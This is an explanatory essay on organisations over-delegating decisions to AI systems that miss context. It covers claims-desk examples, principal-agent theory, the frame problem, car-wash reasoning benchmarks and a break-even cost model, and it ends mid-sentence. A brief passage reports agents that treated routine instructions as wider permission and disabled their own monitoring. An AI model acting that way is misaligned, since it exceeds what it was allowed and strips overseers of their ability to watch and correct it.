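# Over-delegation of decisions to machines that miss the context, and how incentives shape it

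## Handing a decision to a machine: the terms and the parties

An organisation delegates a decision to a machine when the machine's output determines the outcome, whether or not a person formally signs off. Insurers delegate decisions on claims, banks delegate decisions on loans, and employers delegate the initial screening of job applications. The machine may be a fixed rule, such as refusing any claim that arrives more than sixty days after the damage. It may also be a statistical model fitted to past cases, or a language-model agent, which is a program that reads documents and acts on them with little step-by-step instruction. Delegation is often worthwhile because machines are faster, cost less, and make fewer errors than people on many routine tasks. Problems arise when the right decision depends on a fact that the machine lacks or gives no weight. These problems get worse when the people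 who choose how far to rely on the machine do not bear the consequences of its mistakes.

### A refusal at the claims desk

In a hypothetical case, a policyholder reports a ruined kitchen floor to a home insurer and sends photographs, a plumber's invoice and a covering note. A system compares the file with the policy and with past claims, then shows a clerk the recommendation "refuse", a score of 0.87, and a one-line reason, that the policy does not cover slow leaks. The clerk can accept with one click, but to pay the claim, the clerk must pick another outcome and type a justification. Departing from the machine's recommendation is called an override. A manager evaluates the clerk partly on how many files the clerk closes in a day. If the clerk accepts the refusal and it is wrong, because the policyholder explained in the covering note that the pipe burst overnight, the policyholder pays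 for the floor.

The screen shows both information and a recommendation. The date on the plumber's invoice is information, which the clerk still has to weigh. "Refuse" is a recommendation, so the weighing has already happened. The decision is the act that commits the insurer, here the refusal sent under the clerk's name, so on paper the clerk decides. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) focus instead on what the person does with the output. They reserve "AI delegation" for cases in which someone carries a machine's recommendation or framing into a consequential decision with little checking, little comparison with alternatives, or less thought of their own. Asking a chatbot for background need not count, but acting on its answer may. By that test, a clerk who reads the covering note and still agrees with the machine has made a decision, while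 one who clicks after two seconds has delegated it, even though the insurer's records look the same in both cases.

A system can also do much of the choosing before a person approves the result. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) makes this point about recruiters, credit officers and procurement directors, who give their approval after a system has ranked the options, condensed the evidence and set the default. At the claims desk, a clerk who reads only the machine's summary won't consider the burst pipe if the summary leaves out the covering note.

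The rules around an AI's recommendation give it its force as a default. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) imagines two workplaces where the same AI recommends how to divide up the work. In one, staff can question the recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In the other, the recommendations become assignments that employees must justify overriding. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, found both arrangements in interviews with 16 workers in the United States. Clinicians treated checking and overruling the software as part of their job, but a recruiting director said that once the recommendation is there, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." The interviews show that such workplaces exist but provide little evidence of how common they are.

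Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, set out a four-step scale: the person works alone; the person leads and the machine assists; the machine leads and asks the person to confirm; the machine acts alone. When they surveyed Americans about 100 tasks, most respondents wanted the person to lead, and no task drew an overall preference for full automation. If an insurer's claims clerks must type a justification to override the machine, their desk works more like "machine leads", even if the insurer sincerely describes it as "person leads, machine assists". If the clerks never override the machine, the desk is in effect fully automated.

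### Formal and real authority

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over decisions *real authority*. They argue that whether the person with formal authority also has real authority depends on who knows what.

In their model a superior and a subordinate must choose among several projects, and at the start neither knows which are good. Each can investigate, at a cost in effort. The superior learns the truth with probability $E$, the subordinate with probability $e$. A superior who has learned the truth picks the project she likes best, worth $B$ to her. A superior who has learned nothing approves whatever the informed subordinate proposes, because a blind pick of her own could be disastrous. The proposal is worth $\alpha B$ to her on average, where $\alpha$, a number above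 0 and at most 1, measures how well the subordinate's interests match hers. With $g(E)$ as the cost of her own effort, her expected payoff is

$$EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g(E).$$

The middle term represents rubber-stamping. Here the clerk is the superior and the machine is the subordinate. The machine always has a recommendation, so $e = 1$. If the clerk properly examines one file in ten, $E = 0.1$, and the machine's output decides the other nine, although the clerk's name is on them.

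If the superior knows nothing, approval is her best move, so she need not be lazy or confused to approve. She chooses how much to investigate, and in the model she investigates more when she has more at stake (a larger $B$) and when she trusts the proposal less (a smaller $\alpha$). At the claims desk, the clerk takes the superior's role, so the $B$ that governs the clerk's effort is the clerk's own stake in getting the file right. The claimant's floor affects that stake only as far as the insurer or the clerk's conscience makes it matter to the clerk.

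Aghion and Tirole list conditions that shift real authority downwards while the organisation chart stays the same. Two of these are overload and urgency, both of which are present at a claims desk with a backlog. A superior with too many matters to watch learns little about each. The less time a decision allows, the less carefully the superior checks it, and a superior who trusts the subordinate enough approves without checking at all.

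Rubber-stamping differs from forbearance, in which a superior could overrule a decision but chooses not to, saving interventions for matters that count. An insurer that tells its clerks to follow the machine's recommendation on every claim under $200 has delegated on purpose, and may be right to do so. A clerk who signs refusals of $20,000 claims without reading them has given the machine real authority that nobody decided to give it.

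An ignorant superior approves every proposal in the model only because it explicitly assumes that even a proposal that suits the subordinate better is no worse for her than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole point out that if some proposals would do her real harm, she can still use her formal authority to demand verifiable evidence that rules those out before she signs. A clerk, for example, could decline to sign a refusal until the system shows the policy clause and the photograph it relies on. Formal authority over a well-informed machine is therefore useful, provided the clerk has the time and standing to use it.

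Unlike a human subordinate, a machine doesn't need authority as a motive to work. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior sometimes wants to give up control, because a subordinate who expects to get his way works harder at finding good projects. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) rebuilds that model with an AI in it. The AI learns about the projects without extra effort, so only the human's effort needs protecting.

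### Who answers to whom

The clerk's delegation to the machine is the last in a longer chain of delegations. Economists call a person who engages another to act on their behalf a *principal*, and the person engaged an *agent*. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on Jensen and Meckling's classic 1976 account, which defines an agency relationship as a contract that engages an agent in this way and gives them some authority to decide. When the two sides differ in interests or information, the arrangement has costs: what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on giving assurances, and the loss that remains because the agent still decides some things differently from how the principal would have.

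The insurer's owner hires the manager, the manager directs the clerk, and the clerk, in practice, relies on the machine. The claimant is not part of this chain.

| Party | Effort | Cost of an error | Who blames them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Chooses and pays for the system | Loses the money on a wrong payment; keeps it on a wrong refusal, unless the claimant complains, sues or leaves | Regulators, courts, the press |
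| Manager | Supervises clerks, watches the desk's figures | A missed target, perhaps a smaller bonus | The owner |
| Clerk | Reads the file, makes calls, types the reason for an override | Little money; a mark in the evaluation if the error surfaces | The claimant on the telephone, and the manager |
| Machine | Computing time, which the owner pays for | None | Nobody usefully; the blame lands on whoever bought, configured or followed it |
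| Claimant | Gathers documents, appeals | The repair bill after a wrong refusal | Nobody |

The clerk does all the work of a careful check, but most of the benefit goes to the claimant. A wrong refusal is the error that hurts the claimant most, yet it can look like a saving to the clerk's superiors.

The machine's row is nearly empty. An employee may prefer leisure, perks or a bigger department, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that an artificial agent has no interests of its own, so that source of conflict with the principal disappears. Two other sources remain. The first is that nobody can write down the principal's objective completely. An insurer that wants to pay what it owes may instead give the system the objective of matching what clerks decided in past files. The second is that the machine may act on inputs the principal never sees and would have rejected.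 Since the machine has no interests, the ones that push delegation up or down belong to the people around it.

The person blamed for a decision in this chain may not be the one who controlled it. Lee and colleagues interviewed bank staff who worked with automated underwriting systems that approved or refused loans, and who then had to explain the result. One banker said of refused customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Lee and colleagues use the term *accountability-authority asymmetry* for cases where workers remain answerable for outcomes after some or all of the authority to decide them has moved to the system. The bankers' formal authority had also moved, whereas the insurance clerk keeps the formal right to pay. That right makes the clerk easier to blame but does not by itself make the clerk better informed.

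Many organisations also buy the machine from someone else. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, calls this "stacked delegation", because the organisation hands judgement to a system whose limits an outside vendor has set. The vendor trains the model towards values it has chosen, the organisation writes the instructions and the workflow, and the employee types the query. The organisation and the employee can steer the model only within the range the vendor left open. Park put business dilemmas to an open-weight model, one whose internals anyone may download, before and after the training that instils such values. The trained version changed its recommendation far less readily when the circumstances gave a legitimate reason to change it. Closed commercial models were at least as rigid, but the evidence about them is less direct because no "before" version is available. An insurer that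 wants to treat claims more leniently after a flood may find that new instructions change its system's decisions less than they would change a clerk's. An organisation that trains and runs its own model has more room to adjust how it behaves.

### Too much, too little, and the habits behind them

*Over-delegation* means letting a machine decide cases in which a person's decision would have been worth the extra time and money, counting harm to those affected. The burst pipe is such a case if ten minutes spent reading the covering note would have spared the claimant a bill of thousands. *Under-delegation* means keeping a decision from the machine, or overruling it, when the machine's decision would have been better, or as good for less time and money. A clerk under-delegates by spending ten minutes on every stolen-bicycle claim that comes with a receipt and police report, then paying what the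 machine recommended, or by overruling sound recommendations on a hunch.

Engineers and psychologists have older terms for reliance on automation. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley used *misuse* for relying on it too much and *disuse* for relying on it too little. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) tied both terms to what a rational decision-maker would do to maximise gains or minimise losses, but left open whose gains and losses count. A clerk with a daily quota may lose nothing by signing unread refusals, so if only the clerk's losses count, there is no misuse. The term over-delegation also takes the claimant's losses into account. Parasuraman and Riley had a third term, *abuse*, for when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for its effect on human performance, which means some of the fault lies with them rather than with the person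 using the system.

Over- and under-delegation describe how an organisation divides its cases, while automation bias and algorithm aversion describe how people respond to machines. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking, or to miss problems the system does not flag. In December 1995 the crew of an American Airlines jet descending towards Cali, in Colombia, typed part of a radio beacon's code into the flight computer. As Dzindolet and colleagues recount, the computer listed the matches and the crew took the top one, which belonged to a beacon near Bogotá, behind them. The aircraft turned towards it and hit a mountain. The crew had been misled by the order of results from a simple lookup table.

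*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject automated advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Dzindolet and colleagues describe an experiment in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 photographs, each shown for three quarters of a second. They saw a detection program's answer only after giving their own. At the end, they chose whether their own answers or the program's would earn them cafeteria coupons. Among those who had just learned that the program had done far better than they had, 81% still chose their own. In a similar experiment, students saw the program's answer first and tended to follow it. They erred on 27% of the photographs that the program had got wrong, compared with 13% of those it had got right. The two experiments measured reliance differently, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it is evidence against dividing people into those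 who trust machines and those who do not.

Over-delegation doesn't require bias or a wrong estimate of how often the machine errs. A clerk with neither may still sign everything, because checking takes an evening and brings the clerk no benefit.

### How many firms use AI, and for what

The standard figures on firms' use of AI come from the OECD (2026), whose members are mostly high-income economies. Across member countries with data, 20.2% of firms reported using AI in 2025, up from 14.2% in 2024 and 8.7% in 2023. Use was much more common among large firms (52.0%) than small ones (17.4%). These figures are quickly going out of date. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports a rise of 17 percentage points in one year, though Finland was already among the leaders.

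Other surveys give very different totals. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* and found that 69% of firms used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, so the 69% may include a good deal of light use.

None of these figures measures decisions. A firm counts the same whether its staff draft emails with a chatbot or its software refuses claims. When statisticians ask what firms use AI for, they find mainly reading and writing. In the European Union in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*, 11.8% of firms with at least ten employees used AI to analyse text, 9.5% to make images, video or audio, and 8.8% to generate language. The survey notes in EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence* show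 that Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, groups workflow automation with help in making decisions, so the category closest to refusing claims is hard to interpret.

The European count excludes insurers, since the notes to Eurostat's dataset in AllThatStats' *Artificial intelligence by size class of enterprise* say it covers "All activities, without financial sector". Such surveys can also miss fixed rules, because a firm may refuse thousands of applications a year using a formula that nobody there would call AI. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno found that most research on language models records intentions, willingness or self-reported use, and that it cannot yet establish how often people let a model's output decide something consequential.

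## What it means for a machine to miss the context

In the kitchen-floor case, the claims system recommended refusal because the policy excludes slow leaks, although the policyholder's covering note explained that the pipe had burst overnight. The insurer can know that the refusal is wrong without knowing what to fix, because faults that need different remedies look the same on the clerk's screen. The note may never have reached the system. The system may have processed the note but still treated the damage as a slow leak. Or it may have registered the burst pipe and recommended refusal anyway, because its developers had built it to do something other than pay valid claims.

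### Missing, overlooked and discounted facts

A *missing fact* never enters the machine's input. The insurer's staff scan the invoice and the photographs but not the note, or the policyholder mentions the burst pipe only by phone. No model can recover a fact that nothing in the file implies, so someone has to collect it, by scanning the whole file or adding a question to the claim form. A better model helps only if it can gather more information. For example, a language-model agent with permission to write to the policyholder might ask how the leak began.

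An *overlooked fact* is in the input, or follows from it by common knowledge, but the machine does not treat it as relevant. For example, the file includes a note with the words "burst overnight", but the machine ignores them and bases its recommendation on the word "leak" in the plumber's invoice. The main remedy is a better model. More training examples can also help if the fact is common enough to appear in them.

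A *discounted fact* is one that the machine detects but gives no weight, because its objective doesn't reward using it. Suppose the insurer trained the system to predict what clerks decided in past files, and those clerks, short of time, refused most leaks without reading the notes. The system may detect the burst pipe and still predict, correctly, that a clerk would have refused. It has made no mistake by the objective it was given. A better model would only imitate the hurried clerks more closely, so the insurer has to change the objective, for instance by training the system on decisions made by careful reviewers who read the whole file.

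| | Better data | A better model | A changed objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | Cures it, if someone collects the fact | Helps only if the model can ask or look things up | No effect |
| Overlooked fact | Helps if training includes similar cases | The main cure | Little effect |
| Discounted fact | Little effect while the objective stays the same | No cure, and may make it worse | Cures it |

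The insurer can often find the fault by changing one thing at a time. If adding the note to the file reverses the recommendation, the fact was missing. If the recommendation changes only after someone adds a sentence pointing out that the policy covers sudden bursts, the machine had overlooked it. If the machine's explanation mentions a covered burst but still ends in refusal, the objective is probably at fault. That last inference is unreliable for language models, because their explanations may not describe what produced the answer.

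### The frame problem

The difficulty of getting a machine to use the right facts is called the *frame problem*, after a narrower, technical problem that the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969 in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted a program to work out by formal logic what its actions would do. Such a program needs statements of what each action changes and what it leaves unchanged. In their example, one person looks up another's telephone number and then dials it. To prove that this plan works, the program needs a premise that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. With $n$ actions and $m$ changeable facts, the programmer might have to write $mn$ such premises. A hundred actions and a thousand facts could require 100,000.

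Logicians have largely solved this version. In 1991 Raymond Reiter showed how to replace the long list with one rule for each changeable fact $F$:

$$F(do(a,s)) \iff \gamma_F^{+}(a,s)\ \lor\ \big(F(s)\land\lnot\gamma_F^{-}(a,s)\big)$$

Here $s$ is a situation and $do(a,s)$ is the situation after action $a$. The term $\gamma_F^{+}$ covers the ways an action can make $F$ true, and $\gamma_F^{-}$ the ways it can make $F$ false. So a fact holds after an action if the action made it true, or if it held before and the action did not make it false. A car is still at home after its owner goes for a walk, because it was there before and walking doesn't move cars. The rule works when someone can list in advance everything that could change each fact. The designer of a warehouse robot may be able to do that, but an insurer can't list everything that might happen to a kitchen.

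The philosopher Daniel Dennett stated the problem in its broad form in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), with a story about three robots. The first robot's spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out, and the bomb comes too, because it is on the same wagon. The robot had information about where the bomb was but had not worked out what that meant for its plan. Its designers then build a second robot that deduces the consequences of whatever it intends to do. The bomb goes off just after this robot proves that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The third robot sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant, but it is still outside the room, marking thousands of them as irrelevant, when the bomb goes off.

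The robot that pulled out the bomb had overlooked a fact. Its successors failed because they had to examine every fact before dismissing it, which saved no time. An insurer would have the same problem if it told clerks to check each file against every possible exception.

Hubert Dreyfus, another philosopher, doubted that explicit rules could sort relevant facts from irrelevant ones. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that any such rule applies only in certain situations, so the machine needs another rule to tell it which situation it is in, and so on without end. He thought skilled people notice the burst pipe without searching a list, because they have experienced similar situations. Dreyfus was writing about programs made of explicit facts and rules. A language model doesn't go through statements one at a time, because training has adjusted it so that some words affect its output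 more than others. The regress therefore doesn't stop it from producing an answer, and researchers can measure whether it gives the right facts enough influence.

### A broken leg and a missing address

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of an unusual case in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). An equation gives a probability of 0.90 that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but a sensible person who learns that he has just broken his leg will disregard that figure.

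The equation has no information about the broken leg. Adding a variable for broken legs helps little, because they are rare and there are endless similar facts, such as a flooded cinema or the professor's child being ill. If such a fact turns up on one night in a thousand, ignoring it lowers the share of correct predictions by about a tenth of a percentage point. An insurer that monitors only its system's overall accuracy would hardly notice the errors on unusual claims, though each one may cost a claimant thousands. A language model given the doctor's message has the fact, so it can fail only by overlooking or discounting it. Meehl's example shows that a person may know something decisive that the equation lacks, but not how well people use such knowledge.

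*The Optimization Trap*, by Jemielniak, takes an example from Virginia Eubanks's research on automated welfare systems in the United States. A benefits intake program requires an address. When a homeless applicant leaves that field empty, the program treats the application like any other incomplete one. A caseworker might see the missing address as a sign of need.

If the form has no space for applicants to explain that they are homeless, the program is missing that fact. If an applicant writes "I sleep at the shelter" in a comment box and a language model reads it but still classes the form as incomplete, the model has overlooked the fact. If the agency has set the program to clear incomplete files as fast as possible, the program might identify the applicant as homeless and close the file anyway, which is discounting the fact. A better model would reliably fix only the overlooking. The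 agency could fix all three problems by changing its rules to accept a shelter's address, which requires no new technology.

### Walk or drive?

*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) recounts that in February 2026 a Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, though the car has to be there to be washed. The deciding fact, that walking leaves the car at home, is one of McCarthy and Hayes's non-effects. The models had this information about cars but failed to apply it.

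IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* reports that sceptics took models' answers to the car wash question as confirmation that AI is not so intelligent. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, run for the software vendor Opper, put the question to each model. Eleven answered correctly on a single try. Over ten tries, five were right every time and 33 were never right. Of 10,000 people given the same two options, 71.5% chose "drive", so the question is less obvious than it looks. Some of the models' correct answers were luck. Perplexity's Sonar first recommended driving because walkers burn calories and food production pollutes. In ten later runs it repeated this reasoning but recommended walking each time.

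A correct answer can also come from a habit of caution. A model that has learned to favour driving will get the car wash right without considering the car. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore tested models on pairs of questions. In one version an unstated constraint applies, as when someone wants to wash a car. In the other it does not, as when someone wants to buy a gift card at the car wash. Let $p_A$ be the probability that a model picks the cautious option (here, driving) when the constraint applies, and $p_R$ the probability that it picks the same option after the researchers remove the constraint. *Selectivity* is the difference:

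$$S = p_A - p_R$$

A model that always says "drive" has $p_A = 1$ and $p_R = 1$, so its selectivity is zero despite a perfect score on the car wash. The researchers built 100 such pairs, typically differing by only a word or two, and gave them to ten models in July 2026. These are some of the results:

| | Cautious when the constraint applies ($p_A$) | Cautious when it doesn't ($p_R$) | Selectivity ($S$) |
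|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

The human figure is somewhat high because the researchers kept only the pairs on which the raters mostly agreed. Even so, the best model matched it. All ten models applied absent constraints more often than they missed real ones. A claims system making the same error would ask for proof of a sudden burst when the claim is for a stolen bicycle. Misses clustered in cases like the car wash, where an object has to be at the destination. On average, the models answered "drive" only 46% of the time when asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car.

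The same researchers also varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres in seven open-weight models. Distance should have made no difference, since the car has to be there to be washed. Instead, the models favoured walking less as the distance grew, along nearly the same curve as for a trip to a coffee shop. The need to bring the car shifted the whole curve towards driving, but in six of the seven models the shift was too small at short distances, and those models switched to "drive" only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. So a model may give a decisive fact some weight, but too little. A claims system of this kind could approve a borderline claim because a pipe burst, yet still refuse one where the other signs of a slow leak are strong.

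Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 requests that cannot work as stated, such as fuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and surrounded the flaw with numbers that could prompt a model to calculate. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the 12 models they tested, caught the flaw and declined to proceed on 54.8% of the requests, and GPT-5.5 did so on 45.5%. These rates don't represent everyday use, because the researchers kept requests that a strong model had already failed. More tellingly, models sometimes noticed the flaw and went ahead anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 did this on 13.5% of the requests, and GLM-5.1 on 44%. When the researchers took such cases from four models and asked about the underlying fact on its own, each model answered correctly more than 90% of the time.

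A model that notices a flaw and goes ahead anyway may be discounting the flaw, perhaps because training rewarded it for doing what users ask. It may also be failing to connect a known fact to the decision. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tests for that connection in two open models. A simple classifier trained on each model's internal activity detected whether the hidden constraint applied with 94.5% accuracy for Qwen3-14B and 88% for GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers then copied the internal activity from a prompt that stated the constraint into a run where it was only implied. This moved Qwen3-14B's answer strongly towards the correct one but hardly affected GPT-OSS-20B's. GPT-OSS-20B apparently held the information without using it, although the researchers may have copied the activity at a point where it no longer affected the answer.

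Adding a line to the instructions may not fix all this. Wu and colleagues found that telling two models to check feasibility first raised their scores substantially. But every request in that test contained a flaw, so an instruction that made the models flag every request as flawed would also have raised the scores. Li, Zhang and colleagues tried three such prompts on four models, using paired questions. Only one of the twelve combinations reliably improved selectivity, and by just 0.04.

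A good instruction may also stop working when it is part of a longer prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes a short prompt that had Claude Sonnet 4.6 work through the situation, task, action and result in order. With that prompt alone, the model answered the car wash question correctly 100 times out of 100. With the same text inside two longer prompts of the kind that companies use in products, it succeeded in none of 20 tries with one and 6 of 20 with the other. The result covers only one question and one model, but a claims system usually runs on long instructions too.

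### Rules that nobody wrote into the request

Newer releases have overtaken the latest models in these car-wash tests, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The best evidence on more recent models comes from longer and more realistic work. *FDE-Gym* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) turns real business projects into 95 tasks in which an agent has to improve a customer's system, such as one that handles delivery claims or requests for medical treatment. Simulated employees know rules that the request leaves out. A score of 0 means the agent did no better than leaving the system alone, and a score of 1 matches an expert's solution.

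On 20 of the tasks, the researchers compared agents that received all the rules with agents that had to discover them. Three leading models, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 0.73 to 0.82 with the rules and 0.39 to 0.62 without. Part of the drop comes from a penalty, which nobody had told the agents about, for each question they asked the customer's staff. Before that penalty, the systems they delivered scored 0.81 to 0.90 with the rules and 0.63 to 0.80 without, a smaller drop.

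Across all 95 tasks, the three models asked 10 to 12 questions per task and obtained 72% to 85% of the key facts that the staff held, so agents can fill in many missing facts themselves. But in the 73 cases where one of the three collected every key fact, the delivered system reached 0.8 only 27 times. Some of that shortfall must be ordinary engineering difficulty, since none of the models averaged above 0.82 even with the rules supplied. Yang and colleagues are still collecting results from human experts, so nobody can yet compare the agents with a human contractor on the same tasks. Buying a cheap model is also risky. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored below zero on 79 of the 95 tasks, which means the customer would have done better to leave the system alone.

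The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects that clients paid people to do, and measures how often the agents' work is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Agents probably could not have gained so much without reading clients' briefs better, because work that ignores what the client evidently wanted would fail. But the index does not separate a grasp of context from skill at drawing, coding or editing video. Clients also write freelance briefs for outsiders, so the briefs contain most of what matters. People write claims files for other purposes, so a file may omit a deciding fact that someone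 mentioned in a telephone call.

Agents can also misjudge how much an instruction permits. In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had taken routine instructions as wider permission, according to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. The cause remains unsettled.

### Does AI make organisations less rational?

The management scholar Dariusz Jemielniak builds a general argument on such failures. In *The Optimization Trap*, published in 2026, he contends that AI often makes an organisation's decisions less rational even when it makes predictions more accurate. His reasoning runs as follows:

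1. A rational decision requires more than the best option for a fixed goal. People must also notice when the usual categories don't fit, and ask whether the goal is worth pursuing. Here he follows Herbert Simon, who argued that real decision-makers have too little information and time to find the best option and settle for one that is good enough.
2. An AI system needs a measurable target, so organisations give it a stand-in for what they care about. One American healthcare algorithm used past spending to represent patients' medical needs. It underestimated the needs of Black patients, because they had historically received less spending for the same level of illness.
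3. The system works on data that people have already stripped of its circumstances. It puts an unusual case into an existing category and cannot tell that the category is wrong, as with the applicant who has no address.
4. The output looks rational because it is consistent, fast and numerically precise. Staff defer to it, and the organisation gradually stops questioning its own assumptions.
5. AI therefore lowers the rationality of many consequential decisions, although it remains useful for narrow computational tasks.

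Others share his starting point. An earlier article in MIT Sloan Management Review argued that human judgement, unlike calculation, takes in social and historical context and draws on imagination and empathy. But his conclusion is about a change for the worse, so it requires a comparison with what the organisation did before.

Clerks and rulebooks leave out context too. A rule against claims more than sixty days old excludes the policyholder who spent those days in hospital, whether a clerk or a computer applies it. A caseworker with orders to reject incomplete forms would also turn away the homeless applicant. Jemielniak concedes that officials used their discretion "sometimes well, sometimes badly". He describes cases in which machines failed but does not count how often people failed on comparable files, so his examples cannot show that AI made decisions worse overall. They do support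 the narrower worry that a program, unlike a clerk, cannot bend an absurd rule or ask a supervisor about it unless someone builds in a way to do so. A flaw in the program also affects every claimant whose case has the same feature, while a clerk's blind spot affects only the files that clerk handles.

The claim about stripped data fits older scoring systems better than language models, because a model that reads the covering note doesn't need a box marked "burst pipe". Jemielniak also writes that AI systems cannot "step back and ask whether the problem has been correctly framed", and Yang and colleagues came close to testing this. In one of their scenarios, a vice president at a drilling company asks for a daily summary email and a chatbot. The company is actually losing money because a script attributes downtime to the wrong party, but the vice president has declared that script out of scope.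 The researchers expected misdirected requests like this to be the main obstacle. For the three leading models, however, replacing a correct statement of the problem with the sponsor's original request lowered scores by only 0.04 on average, with a 95% interval from a gain of 0.03 to a loss of 0.14. Weaker models lost more. The leading models could apparently work out what the customer needed when the documents and staff around them contradicted the request.

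A model that can read free text has access to many facts it would otherwise lack, but it may still overlook them, as the car-wash results show. Better models overlook less. However, reading more text would not fix the healthcare algorithm. A language model given every doctor's note and the same target would predict spending more accurately and still underrate how ill the same patients are. The people who buy and configure the system have to choose a target closer to illness, and if the wrong target also saves them money, they have little reason to look for the error.

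## How much delegation is too much

A machine that misses the context of some claims can still be the best choice for the desk as a whole, because clerks also make mistakes and their time costs money. An organisation should delegate a group of cases when

$$e_M\,c \;<\; e_P\,c + h$$

Here $e_M$ is the share of those cases the machine gets wrong, $e_P$ is the share a person would get wrong, $c$ is the average cost of an error to everyone it affects, and $h$ is the cost of the person's time per case. The formula leaves out the cost of running the machine because it is usually so small per case. Delegating when the left side is larger than the right is over-delegation, and keeping the cases with a person when it is smaller is under-delegation.

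### The claims desk in numbers

Suppose an error costs $1,000 on average and each claim takes $30 of a clerk's time. Ordinary claims depend on facts the machine handles well. Unusual claims, such as the burst pipe, depend on a fact the machine lacks or does not treat as relevant. The figures below are invented.

| | Ordinary claim | Unusual claim |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's error rate | 2% | 60% |
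| Clerk's error rate | 6% | 20% |
| Expected cost if the machine decides | $20 | $600 |
| Expected cost if the clerk decides, including time | $90 | $230 |

If $u$ is the share of claims that are unusual, the expected cost per claim is

$$\text{machine: } 1000\,[0.02(1-u)+0.60u] = 20 + 580u$$

$$\text{clerk: } 1000\,[0.06(1-u)+0.20u] + 30 = 90 + 140u$$

If 5% of claims are unusual, the machine costs $49 per claim and the clerk $97, so the insurer should delegate. If 20% are unusual, the machine costs $136 and the clerk $118, so the clerk should decide. The two cost the same when the share of unusual claims is $u = 70/440$, or about 16%.

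An insurer should sometimes delegate to the machine even when the clerk is more accurate. The clerk makes fewer errors than the machine once unusual claims pass 9% of the total, but until they pass 16%, the reduction in errors isn't worth $30 a claim. The break-even point rises as machines improve. If a new model errs on 30% of unusual claims instead of 60%, the insurer should delegate unless more than half of all claims are unusual.

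These averages don't show who bears the errors. With 5% unusual claims, the machine gets 4.9% of all claims wrong, and about three in five of those errors fall on people with unusual claims, who each have a 60% chance of a wrong decision. Delegating the whole desk is still cheaper than giving it all to clerks. An insurer that wants to treat claimants evenly might therefore keep more claims with clerks than the formula requires. Sending only the unusual claims to clerks would be better still, though any signal the insurer uses to identify them will be imperfect.

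### Whose losses count

The $1,000 covers harm to claimants as well as to the insurer. Suppose $800 of it falls on the claimant, who has to live with a wet floor, borrow money for repairs and spend evenings on an appeal. The other $200 falls on the insurer, which has to handle complaints and loses some customers. For any error cost $c$, the break-even share of unusual claims is

$$u^* = \frac{0.04 + 30/c}{0.44}$$

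If the insurer counts only its own $200, the break-even share of unusual claims rises from 16% to 43%. If 20% of claims are unusual, the machine appears to cost $27 per claim and the clerk $48. By delegating, the insurer saves about $20 per claim, while claimants lose about $38. When the share of unusual claims is between 16% and 43%, the insurer gains by over-delegating, even if it estimates the error rates perfectly.

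If an error costs the insurer less than $75, the machine looks cheaper even when every claim is unusual. An insurer that counts only its own losses has good reason to have clerks check payments but little reason to have them check refusals, because it loses money on a wrong payment and keeps it on a wrong refusal. The clerk has a different break-even point, since the clerk pays for neither the salary nor the floor.

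The standard applies to a particular group of cases, and the answer for one group may not hold for another. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, prove how different the two questions are. They consider a principal who is unsure both how accurate an agent's beliefs are and how far its values match her own. Suppose first that the values match. She should then hand over every possible decision only if she *totally trusts* the agent, which means that for any quantity $X$ and any threshold $t$,

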